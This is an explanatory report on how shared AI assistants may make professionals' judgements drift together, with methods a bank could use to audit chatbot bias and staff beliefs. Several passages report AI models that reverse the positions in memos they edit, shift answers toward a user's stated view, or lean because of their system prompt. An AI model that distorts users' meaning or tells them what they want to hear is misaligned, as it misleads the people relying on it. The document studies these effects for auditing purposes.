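Compared with other reports, those that cited FactSet came to use 26% more distinct sources, cover 24% more topics and apply 21% more methods. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to those of other analysts covering the same firm. The reports also prompted less trading, so investors may have found them less informative.

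#### Why more evidence might not help

Xue and colleagues think the assistant gave analysts more information than they had time to process. Accuracy fell mostly among analysts who covered many firms, worked in small teams, or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Analysts with more time lost little or no accuracy. The reports also contained more conflicting signals after the launch, with some sources pointing to higher earnings and others to lower.

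To check whether the evidence itself had got worse, the researchers trained a statistical model (a random forest) to predict earnings from the signals in each report, the firm's past figures and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall after the launch. This is not conclusive, because the model could have predicted earnings from the past figures and other forecasts alone. But in a separate test, the signals in FactSet reports predicted changes in earnings about as well as before, which also suggests that the problem was how analysts used the signals.

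Another explanation is that different reports began to cite FactSet. The share that did rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, and the researchers saw only these citations, not whether anyone had used Mercury. An analyst short of time might both turn to FactSet and make worse forecasts. The researchers found that the kinds of analysts who used FactSet changed little, apart from a shift toward small brokerages and large teams. They also repeated the analysis for reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ and found no comparable changes. Neither check can rule out that analysts turned to FactSet on their hardest reports.

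Evidence from Italy's ban on ChatGPT seems to point the other way. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same firms. Xue and colleagues write that this research also indicates that access to AI improves accuracy. They suggest that a general chatbot saves time on routine work, while an assistant connected to a large database supplies more material to read. If so, the two kinds of assistant could have opposite effects on the same analyst.

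#### What this means for a group

After the launch, a brokerage's analysts seemed to consult a wider range of evidence, but their individual forecasts got worse. Counting sources would have misled the brokerage, because most people would take wider evidence as a sign of careful, independent work.

Whether the analysts' combined forecast also got worse depends on how the correlation between their errors changed, which Xue and colleagues did not measure. Suppose ten analysts each have an error variance of 1, and their errors correlate at 0.5. The error variance of their average is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55. If a new assistant raises each analyst's error variance to 1.2 but leads them to different sources, so that the correlation falls to 0.3, the average has an error variance of 1.2 × (0.3 + 0.7/10), or about 0.44. The group is then more accurate even though every analyst is less accurate. The opposite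 happened to the credit officers, whose average got worse although each of them improved.

Alternatively, Mercury may have led everyone to the same additional sources, in which case individual accuracy and independence would have fallen together. The average number of sources per report doesn't show which happened, because twenty reports with thirty sources each may all cite the same thirty.

### Comparing the four studies

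| Study | Event | What the researchers measured | Did they observe who used AI? | How they allowed for new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | ChatGPT outages | Retail trades and share prices | No | Left out company news and scheduled announcements |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | ChatGPT's launch | Crowd forecasts on the same questions | No | Used the eventual outcomes |
| Qiu and colleagues | New model versions | Topics in users' messages | Yes, everyone in the data did | Assumed that other influences change smoothly |
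| Xue and colleagues | AI added to FactSet | Analysts' sources and forecasts | Only whether a report cited FactSet | Compared analysts covering the same firms |

The studies agree most clearly that people's behaviour changes when their access to AI changes. Retail investors trade less during outages, and analysts cite more sources after an assistant launches. The studies also suggest that an assistant shouldn't be judged by its effect on one person's output, since more trading or a richer report can come with worse decisions.

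The studies disagree about convergence. The study by He reports that ChatGPT makes investors more alike, Spiro finds no convergence among forecasters beyond their shared movement toward the truth, and the trends in WildChat differ between models. The disagreement may partly reflect differences between the people studied. Skilled forecasters were more accurate than the models and had good reason to ignore them, while a retail investor with no training might reasonably trust ChatGPT more than her own judgment.

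The two finance studies also seem to disagree about the effect of more information. One finds less sign of shared overreaction in firms with more recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT then gives its users more varied answers. The other, by Xue and colleagues, finds that additional information overwhelms busy analysts. Both could be true, because more information might make people's errors larger but also less alike, as in the example of the ten analysts.

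A two-hour outage can show only what people do differently right away, and the test of whether the Metaculus crowd moved uses forecasts from only two or three months after ChatGPT's launch. Drift could be too slow for either test to detect. The WildChat and FactSet data cover a longer period, but the WildChat data contain topics instead of judgements, and the FactSet data don't record what the assistant told anyone.

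None of the four studies recorded a person's private first judgement, the assistant's answer and what the person believed afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in a randomized experiment, where they knew which assistant each forecaster could consult, but their participants were not coworkers and did not use the assistant over a period of months. None of the four measured whether people's errors became more correlated, although that correlation determines how much a group loses when its members consult the same source.

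For analysts, researchers could probably fill that last gap without a new experiment. The database that Xue and colleagues used contains individual analysts' earnings forecasts, and companies later publish their actual earnings. Researchers could measure how similar FactSet users' errors on the same firm were before and after December 2023, and do the same for analysts who relied on other providers. If only the FactSet users' errors became more alike, that would be much better evidence of a shared assistant's influence than trading volumes or chat topics.

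## Auditing the assistant: which way it leans and when it changes

Suppose a bank's officers expected 4% of loans to default in January and expect 6% in December, with no relevant news in between. If their chatbot's answer was 6% all year, the officers may have moved toward that answer. If its answer was 3%, something else moved them. The bank can tell these cases apart only if it recorded the chatbot's answers at the time, because the vendor may have replaced the model since. The study of Metaculus forecasts had this problem because it relied on newer models' answers.

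Chat logs preserve some answers, but officers ask different things in their own words and often reveal what they already think. To see whether the chatbot itself has changed, the bank has to ask it the same questions in the same way each time. Nobody seems to have published such an audit from inside a firm, so the bank would need to borrow most of its methods from tests of political bias.

### Questions, wordings and a log

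The audit needs a fixed set of perhaps forty questions that the bank has to decide, such as what share of restaurant loans will default next year, or whether to lend more to small firms. Some should be control questions, to rule out news as the cause of a change in the answers. Others should have known answers, because the test for shared errors requires a list of the chatbot's typical mistakes.

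Each question needs several wordings. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models on 24 political issues and finds that their stances stay the same under different prompting methods in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Changing the language of the prompt had the largest effect. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also reports that models' neutrality shifts with the language, so a bank with offices in several countries should ask in each of their languages. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses 300 configurations per model and separates the variation due to language, wording and answer format.

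The chatbot can also answer the same wording differently, so the bank has to ask each wording several times. Suppose its forecasts of the default rate have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between wordings and 1 point between repeats of one wording. If the bank asks one wording fifty times, the average has a standard error of √(0.25 + 1/50), or 0.52 points. If it uses the same number of queries to ask ten wordings five times each, the standard error is √(0.25/10 + 1/50), or 0.21 points.

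The bank should run these queries through the product its staff use, with document search switched on and the usual system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation). It should keep the audit's results out of the search index, or the chatbot may find its own old answers and repeat them.

The bank then keeps a version log with the date of every change to the model, the system prompt, the search settings and the documents the chatbot can search. It reruns the audit after each change, and once a month in case the vendor changes something without notice. If a new model and a new batch of documents arrive together, the bank can run the new model on the old documents to see which of them changed the answers.

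Some differences between runs will be noise. If both runs use the same ten wordings, and each wording affects both versions equally, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2 points. But a bank that tests forty questions at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms per rerun. It can repeat the questions that raised an alarm, and run the whole audit twice before anything changes to see how much the answers normally vary. A real change can also make the chatbot more accurate, as when new repayment data imply 6% and its answer rises from 4% to 6%.

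### How editing changes a position

Asking the chatbot for its opinion isn't enough, because officers also use it to edit memos. Tsirtsis and colleagues, whose model of a memo-polishing assistant appeared earlier, measured how nine language models change other people's arguments. The models came from five families, and all except GPT-5.6 Luna had downloadable weights. The researchers asked them to improve social media posts and turn single-sentence arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics in all, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

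The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with five embedding-based classifiers. They defined the editing bias as the score after editing minus the score before. One post about feminism went from 0.70 to 0.97. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it pushed them toward "in favour" on five of six topics and toward "against" on atheism. Other model families showed largely similar biases.

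The main analysis leaves out edits that reversed the author's position, on the assumption that few people would publish them. But a busy officer might, and the reversals went in one direction more often than the other. The table gives the lowest and highest reversal rates among the nine models when they turned arguments into posts.

| Topic | Arguments against that became posts in favour | Arguments in favour that became posts against |
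|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 9–29% | 0.2–1.9% |
| Minimum wage | 8–27% | 0.2–2.7% |
| Gun control | 15–37% | 0.2–2.7% |
| Death penalty | 0.3–2.2% | 11–23% |
| Cloning | 4–8% | 3–6% |

On the first four topics, all nine models reversed arguments mostly in the same direction. The classifiers were wrong about 10% of the time on these arguments, but random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions. Still, no human readers checked the scores. Some reversals came from missed sarcasm, as when a post mocking alarm about melting ice became a call for climate action. Credit memos contain less sarcasm, so their reversal rates may be lower.

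Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write what it believed about each topic. The correlation between these stated opinions and the editing biases was 0.41, so the opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in the biases. On atheism, models that expressed a favourable opinion tended to edit posts against it. Judging from the published examples, this may be because the models replaced mockery of religion with respectful language. If so, an assistant might also weaken a blunt memo that calls a loan reckless by making it more polite.

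The bank could test this with its own old memos. It would have the chatbot polish some that favour more lending and some that oppose it, then ask readers to score the original and polished versions without knowing which is which. If memos that scored 0.2 before polishing score 0.30 afterwards, and memos that scored 0.8 score 0.78, the differences between authors have shrunk by a fifth. The assistant's two parameters in the opinion-dynamics model are then m = 0.8, the fraction of those differences that remains, and ν = 0.7, the neutral point where editing changes nothing.

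### When the instructions cause the lean

The bank's own settings can also make the assistant lean one way. On the social network X, a feature called "Explain this post" uses the language model Grok to give background on other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the feature from X's published prompt, with web search on, and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They ran each post five times and got three claims per explanation, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim's position.

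For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the author's side and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

They then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. The third reads "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Including it added about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so someone reading the prompt could easily have missed its effect. The test covers one topic and posts from 2016, but the bank could use the same method on its own system prompt.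 For example, it could run the audit with and without an instruction such as "be commercially minded", which might make the chatbot more favourable to lending.

Broader instructions can also change which way an assistant leans. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B to support conservative views, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and, with stronger wording, reversed. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that prompts describing an organization's culture substantially changed models' views on sustainability. It warns that firms may receive advice that matches their existing culture. A bank that tells a chatbot it is cautious may get cautious advice and mistake it for outside confirmation.

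### What developers' tests measure

Developers publish their own bias tests, which a bank might hope to use in place of an audit. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, where each pair asks for help from opposing political perspectives. A model scores well on even-handedness if it helps both sides with similar depth and evidence. The test also records refusals and whether answers acknowledge opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Not all the models ran with a system prompt, so the comparison is approximate.

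Scores like these can change between versions. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, so a bank whose staff make neither kind of request might notice no difference.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader checks answers for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that inflames the user's position, dismissal of the user's view, and unjustified refusals. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models, and bias appeared mainly in answers to charged questions. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all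 ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is weak evidence about the political ones.

Neither test would show the bank what the chatbot's own judgement is. A chatbot could score 100% for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for and against lending more to small firms, yet recommend more lending every time an officer asks what to do. The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side a model favours. *Clash of Languages* partly fixes this by subtracting the hedging and refusals on one side from those on the other.

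Both developers' tests focus on US politics. Anthropic tests single answers rather than conversations, and OpenAI leaves out web search, although workplace assistants often rely on it. Neither test covers professional judgements about risk, cost or strategy.

The graders in both tests are language models, so changing the grader can also change the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness ratings, more than the 85% that Anthropic observed with human graders. But the two models gave Llama 4 considerably different overall scores. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A bank that changes its grader could therefore mistake a difference in grading for a shift in the chatbot. It can avoid this by keeping the full text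 of old answers and having the new grader score them again.

### Why the form of the question matters

A vendor's models can look neutral in one test and extremely partisan in another. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) covers a test by the design studio Convovo, which asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races, without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

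Some evidence supports OpenAI's point. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish political issues, across 77 kinds of writing task. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, and only Grok stood out clearly, on migration, crime and gender.

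A forced-choice question can reveal a preference that doesn't show in ordinary answers, but it can also exaggerate the chatbot's influence on people who never ask that way. The bank should therefore word its audit questions the way its officers word theirs. If they usually ask "What are the risks of this loan?", the audit should record which risks the chatbot mentions first, as well as whether it would approve the loan.

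### Leans in professional advice

Political tests would miss a preference for fashionable management ideas. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona that gave seven models workplace dilemmas in 15,000 simulations. The models had to choose, for example, between long-term and short-term growth, or between using technology to replace workers and using it to support them. The seven models usually clustered around the same option, although the researchers had expected the choices to vary with the details of each case. The models often still did so after the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons.

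*CCD-Bench* (2025) similarly found that models favoured options typical of Nordic and Germanic countries when choosing between options that different cultures consider legitimate. The models gave strikingly uniform reasons, mostly about planning for the future and achieving results.

Long-term growth may be the better choice for most companies, so identical advice isn't always wrong. The bank could test whether the chatbot responds to the facts by writing two versions of each case, with details that favour opposite decisions. For example, a restaurant chain might have steady cash flow in one version and three missed payments in the other. If the chatbot recommends approval both times, its advice reflects a general preference rather than the evidence.

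### Whether a second vendor helps

Giving half the staff a second chatbot may only partly offset the first one's lean. In the earlier example, twenty credit officers gave one chatbot a weight of 0.8, which raised the error variance of their average from 0.05 to 0.162. Suppose ten of them switch to an equally accurate chatbot from another vendor. If the two chatbots' errors correlate at 0.77, the figure from the forecasting study, the variance falls only to 0.144. That correlation probably overstates how much error the models share, but even with unrelated errors the variance would be 0.082. The bank would need four chatbots with unrelated errors to bring the variance below the original 0.05.

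These calculations also assume that each chatbot's errors average out to zero over many questions. If all the vendors' models are biased towards lending, adding vendors doesn't remove that bias. The editing study and the workplace dilemmas both suggest that models from different companies often lean the same way.

But chatbots don't always lean the same way. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, the Chinese model DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while most other models took the opposite position. The study of corporate responsibility found that a firm could get different advice on sustainability from Claude than from Llama. If two chatbots lean in opposite directions, their effects on the bank's average may cancel, but the staff can split into two camps. Suppose one chatbot's estimates of default rates are two points too high and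 the other's are two points too low. Two officers who start with the same estimate but use different chatbots, each giving theirs a weight of 0.8, would end up 3.2 points apart and would then have a reason to discuss the difference.

The bank can get some of the benefit by including the second chatbot in the audit, without buying it for its staff. Questions on which the two chatbots disagree deserve a closer look, although agreement would be weak evidence that both are right.

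### When each user gets a different answer

A single measurement of a chatbot's lean applies to every user only if the chatbot gives them all the same answers. Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, so their answers can differ between users. Participants in the Algorithms+Elections Project study asked the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small and the researchers call the analysis preliminary, but the data come from real accounts in the days before an election.

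Chatbots can also adjust to what a user says in the question itself. The bank can measure this by adapting OpenAI's design and asking each question in a neutral form and with a stated opinion. Suppose the chatbot forecasts a default rate of 6% when the question is neutral, 5.5% when the officer says she expects 4%, and 6.5% when she says she expects 8%. Its answer moves by a quarter of any difference between her view and its neutral answer. Call this fraction k. If an officer with view x gives the answer a weight w, her new view is

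x + w(1 − k)(neutral answer − x)

With w = 0.8 and k = 0.25, she covers 60% of the distance to 6% instead of 80%. The chatbot's agreement with the user slows the convergence but doesn't stop it, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's results. A bank that has recorded only the neutral answer would therefore underestimate how heavily its officers rely on the chatbot. The chatbot isn't necessarily flattering the officer when it moves toward her figure, because a sensible adviser would also take an expert's estimate into account.

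*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) examined AI-generated financial advice for advisers and clients of different religions. The religious cues changed the phrasing and moral framing of the advice more than the recommended decision. The bank should therefore score recommendations and framing separately.

An audit using only an account with no history would miss the effects of the chatbot's memory, so the bank could also set up test accounts with histories typical of particular departments. If the chatbot describes a loan as an opportunity to the sales account and as a danger to the risk account, it may be making views more uniform within each department while keeping the departments' views different.

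## Auditing the organization: measurements, comparison groups and alarms

A bank that logs its chatbot's answers can tell which way its officers might drift. To find out whether they have drifted, it has to measure the officers' own judgements repeatedly, probably for years. Nobody appears to have done this with staff who share an AI assistant, but most of the methods exist. Psychologists have long measured how far professionals disagree, and some employers have randomized access to AI tools.

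### Proposals and trials so far

The closest existing method is the noise audit, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein described in their 2021 book *Noise*. An organization has many of its professionals judge the same case independently, then measures how much their answers differ. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts all valued one company from the same accounts. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average. *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that underwriters' prices for identical policies at an insurer differed by a median of 55%.

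A bank worried about drift needs to measure dispersion, as a noise audit does, but for the opposite purpose. Kahneman and Sibony want to reduce variability, and they recommend algorithms and AI as one way to do it, provided the algorithms aren't biased. Suppose the insurer gives its underwriters a shared chatbot and the 55% falls to 15%. Someone running a noise audit would call that a success, and it might be one, since two customers with the same risk should pay the same price. But if the chatbot underprices flood risk, all the underwriters will too, and no colleague's higher quote will reveal the mistake.

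It helps to know which kind of noise has fallen. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains the book's three kinds. Some officers are stricter than others on average (level noise), officers react differently to particular cases (pattern noise), and one officer judges the same case differently on different days (occasion noise). Losing occasion noise does the bank no harm, but losing pattern noise is more worrying, because some of it comes from officers knowing different things. To separate these two, the bank has to show some officers the same case twice.

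Delphi studies also begin with separate judgements. Experts answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called IDEA, in which experts write down an estimate and their reasons, discuss them, and then make a second private estimate without having to reach consensus. For a bank, the first round would supply private judgements, and the change between rounds would measure the effect of discussion. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applied IDEA with nine experts, estimates that such a study takes weeks or months.

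Researchers have used AI in Delphi studies, but not to test staff who share an assistant. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) simulates the expert panel with a language model, and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) uses AI to help synthesize the views of small senior panels. A bank should be careful with the second approach, because if a chatbot writes the summary that everyone reads between rounds, it becomes a shared source just when people are about to revise their estimates.

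A newer proposal, *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (Bate and Lloyd, 2026), addresses AI at work directly. It uses "value drift" for a gradual change in what feels normal or acceptable as people adapt to what AI makes easy. One early sign it gives is a manager having AI draft performance feedback, which makes the tone smoother but makes it harder to see who judged what. Bate and Lloyd recommend periodically reviewing AI-mediated decisions in areas such as hiring, and making someone clearly responsible for the reasoning behind each one, but they report no test of these reviews. Value drift is broader than belief drift, since a bank's idea of a good reason could change while its forecasts of defaults stay the same.

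Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026) propose checks on individual uses of AI in *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use*. The user defines the problem, traces the evidence, tests the answer in practice, asks under what conditions it would fail, and keeps logs and old versions so that mistakes can be undone. They say the framework still needs validation. Even if it works, it can't detect drift across a group. Sixty officers could each check the chatbot's sources and question its reasoning, and still all adopt its interpretation of an ambiguous file.

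Qiu and colleagues call for randomized trials with people, which would test the feedback loop more directly than their chat logs could. They suggest that AI companies run these trials on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers run them with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's output. A bank could use such an extension without the vendor's help.

### A worked programme

Suppose a bank asks sixty credit officers thirty questions every quarter. The officers answer each one with a probability in a one-hour session, without using the chatbot or talking to each other. Twenty questions are forecasts that should resolve within a year, such as whether defaults on restaurant loans will exceed 5%. The other ten are control questions based on old loan files with the names removed. For each file, the officers estimate how likely the borrower was to miss a payment in the following three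 years.

New evidence can affect how officers judge even an old file, because they can learn something about all borrowers from a recession. Someone therefore has to decide each quarter, before seeing any answers, whether relevant news has arrived. The bank also needs several matched versions of each file, or officers will remember what they said last time.

An officer's answer in March is private in the sense that she hasn't consulted anyone that day, but it may still reflect what the chatbot told her in January. The bank wants to detect that influence. After the session, it asks the chatbot the same thirty questions, logs the answers and calculates five quantities.

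| Measure | How the bank calculates it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average answer to the control questions, compared with a baseline period | Shifts in opposite directions on different questions |
| Dispersion | Variance of the sixty answers to each question, averaged over questions | A shift that moves everyone equally |
| Distance | Average gap between officers' answers and the chatbot's logged answer | Movement by staff when the chatbot's answer moves the same way |
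| Error correlation | How far officers miss in the same direction on resolved forecasts | An equal error on every question |
| Range of evidence | Number of different documents the officers together cite for five of their answers | Different documents that the chatbot selected |

If the average answer moves from 50% to 90%, the answers have less room to differ, so their variance may fall without any extra agreement. Converting the probabilities to log odds before calculating the variance reduces this problem.

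Error correlation is the slowest of the five measurements to reveal a change. By a rough calculation, a bank that wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise in r from 0.2 to 0.3 needs about 120 resolved questions from before the rise and 120 from after it. At twenty questions a quarter, each set takes a year and a half to collect. Detection takes even longer if many questions depend on the same recession. Shared outcomes also inflate r, as they do on Metaculus, so only a change in r or a difference between groups is informative.

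#### No record from before AI

Most banks would start this programme years after their officers began using chatbots. An insurer that ran a noise audit before 2022 can give its underwriters the same cases again. Others may have old forecasts or first drafts of memos to use as a baseline. A bank with no such records can detect only drift that occurs after it starts measuring. If its measurements stay flat, the chatbot may not have influenced the officers, or they may have adopted its view before the first session. Retired officers who read the same files without AI would provide a rough comparison, although they would lack recent experience.

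#### Questions that never resolve

Nobody may ever learn whether the bank was right to stay out of a new market. The bank can still track mean, dispersion and distance on such questions, because calculating them doesn't require knowing the right answer. To measure error correlation, it needs substitute questions. It could break the decision into smaller forecasts that can be scored later, such as next year's sales in that market, or use old cases whose outcomes the auditors know and the officers don't. Either way, it has to make an assumption it can't check, that people who share mistakes on the substitutes also share them on the larger question.

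#### Surveillance and gaming

Officers who record their private opinions every quarter give their employer information that it could use against them, for example to find out who disagrees with the head of credit. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in the large trial of an AI assistant reported in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*. They analysed only aggregate patterns and saw nothing that workers wrote. A drift audit has to record judgements, so it can't collect that little, but an outside body could hold the names, report only on groups of ten or more, and keep the answers out of appraisals. The bank can also measure distance from the chatbot's logged answers instead of reading anyone's chats. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also ask for long-term measurement that preserves privacy.

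Officers might also game the questions. If the bank pays for accurate first judgements, officers have a reason to consult the chatbot secretly beforehand, and if it rewards disagreement, they can invent some, so it is probably best not to reward the answers. The bank can also include a few questions on which the chatbot makes an odd mistake. If private answers begin to repeat that mistake, officers may be consulting the chatbot during the session, or they may have absorbed the mistake earlier. Supervising a few randomly chosen sessions would help to show which is happening.

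### Comparison groups and what colleagues do to them

The five measures can show that judgements have moved toward the chatbot's answers, but showing that the chatbot caused this requires comparing them with judgements from people, topics or periods without it. An organization can create a comparison group by randomizing access. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, 56 large firms randomly allocated licences for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office programs, among more than 6,000 workers. Most kept to the allocation for six months.

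That trial also shows how a comparison group in a real firm gets diluted. Only 38% of the workers with a licence used Copilot in an average week, while most of those without one could use tools such as ChatGPT. Most firms kept their highest-priority workers out, because participants had only a 50% chance of a licence. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a companion paper, reports that each firm chose its own participants and that five firms left early. A six-month trial would also cover only two of the bank's quarterly sessions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a much shorter experiment at Alibaba, which randomized 647 customer service workers for 17 days, after which the company gave the system to everyone.

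#### How much each design would find

Spillover between colleagues hides part of the chatbot's effect, and the amount hidden depends on the study design. Suppose the chatbot raises an officer's answers to the control questions by 3 points if she uses it herself, by another 1.5 if all her teammates use it, and by another 0.5 if the rest of the bank does. When everyone uses it, answers are 5 points higher than they would be if no one used it.

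| Design | Difference the bank would find, in points | Why it isn't 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random individuals have no access | 3.0 | They pick up the rest from teammates and other teams |
| Random teams have no access | 4.5 | They still read other teams' memos |
| Staggered rollout, team by team | 4.5 until the last team joins | The same, and then no comparison group is left |
| Different chatbots for different teams, where one has 80% of the other's effect | 0.9 | Both groups have moved the same way |
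| Outage during which views go 5% of the way back | 0.25 | Officers remember the chatbot's answers, and old memos still circulate |

Keeping whole teams without access makes the result noisier than keeping individual officers without it, although it looks like the best design. Suppose each answer includes a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the bank compares the average change in thirty officers' answers to the ten control questions between two sessions with the average change in thirty others'. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.2 points. If officers' changes correlate at 0.2 within teams of five, a comparison of whole teams would need a difference of about 4.3 points for the same chance. Both kinds of holdout would therefore be borderline with sixty people. Averaging four sessions before the change and four after would roughly halve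 these figures, if the noise in different sessions is unrelated.

A staggered rollout is easier to defend to staff because everyone gets the tool eventually. Most firms have already introduced a chatbot, but they can still stagger a new version or a connection to internal documents. If influence between teams builds up over time, the last teams' beliefs will have shifted partway before their rollout, so the change measured at that point will understate the tool's effect.

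Comparing teams that use different assistants leaves nobody without one, but it can reveal drift only if the assistants disagree. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models' answers to legal questions converged across model families, settings and prompts, while people disagreed much more. A law firm that compared teams using two vendors' assistants could find almost no difference between the teams, even if both assistants had changed everyone's beliefs a lot.

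Outages affect everyone at once, so the bank doesn't need to keep users and non-users apart, but it needs a short questionnaire that can go out within the hour, before officers switch to a rival chatbot.

#### Randomizing by question

The bank could instead let everyone keep the chatbot but block it on a random half of the topics each quarter. If nobody can ask it about restaurant loans, no officer can pick up its answers about them from a colleague. Its influence can still spread between topics, for example if its pessimistic answers about hotels affect how an officer judges restaurants.

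The experiment may also change how people decide. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines this problem for trials of decision aids. An officer who sees cautious estimates on half her files might become stricter on the other half. With only ten control questions, five on each side, a single unusual file could dominate the result. The bank could draw a new random half each quarter, but influence from earlier quarters would carry over.

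#### Measuring the spillover itself

To detect spillover, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran an experiment at a hospital in China. They first randomized physicians into two groups. In the first group, a random half of the patients got access to a chatbot before their appointment, while in the second group no patients did. Comparing patients with and without access who saw the same physician gives the effect of access. Comparing patients without access across the two groups shows whether physicians carry the chatbot's influence from one patient to the next.

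The chatbot cautioned against medicines far more often than it recommended them, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Over a month and more than 10,000 visits, access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. The organization's decisions therefore shifted toward what the chatbot tended to recommend, although the physicians were not the ones with access to it. An audit that covered only what staff ask an assistant would miss this influence.

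Chen and colleagues found no spillover to patients without access, and the differences between the physician groups disappeared when the experiment ended. But only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so about one in twelve of an exposed physician's patients had consulted it. Colleagues who share an office and all use the same assistant influence each other much more often.

A bank could copy the design by giving access to half the members of some teams and to nobody in the others. In the example above, officers without access in the mixed teams would end up 0.75 points higher than officers in teams where nobody has access. A panel of sixty officers is too small to detect that difference, so a bank would need a much larger one to measure spillover.

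#### The cost of withholding a useful tool

Regular Copilot users spent half an hour less on email each week and finished documents 12% faster. At half an hour a week, keeping thirty officers from the tool for a quarter would take up about 195 hours of their time, compared with a total of 60 hours for everyone to answer the questions. Withholding the tool could do much more harm in other jobs. Dillon and colleagues cite a study in which support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and in a hospital a useful tool might prevent harm to patients.

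An organization can avoid most of this drawback by changing when people get the chatbot's answer. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest requiring users to write down their own thoughts before the AI responds. A browser extension could impose that rule on a random half of the staff. Comparing the two halves would test whether writing first reduces drift, though it wouldn't measure the chatbot's total effect, since both halves would use it. The written thoughts would also provide a record of first judgements on real work, which an hour of test questions can't do.

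### An alarm for slow change

The bank's measurements will vary a little even if nobody's views change, so it needs a rule for how much movement is too much. It first compares each quarter's value with the baseline:

z = (this quarter's value − baseline average) / standard deviation of the baseline values

On an ordinary control chart, an alarm sounds when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. Slow drift may never produce such a value. The cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead:

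S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds h. Subtracting k pulls S back toward zero when there is no shift, and the floor at zero keeps a quiet year from cancelling later evidence of one. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture (Bourazas, 2026), explains that the best k is half the shift one wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

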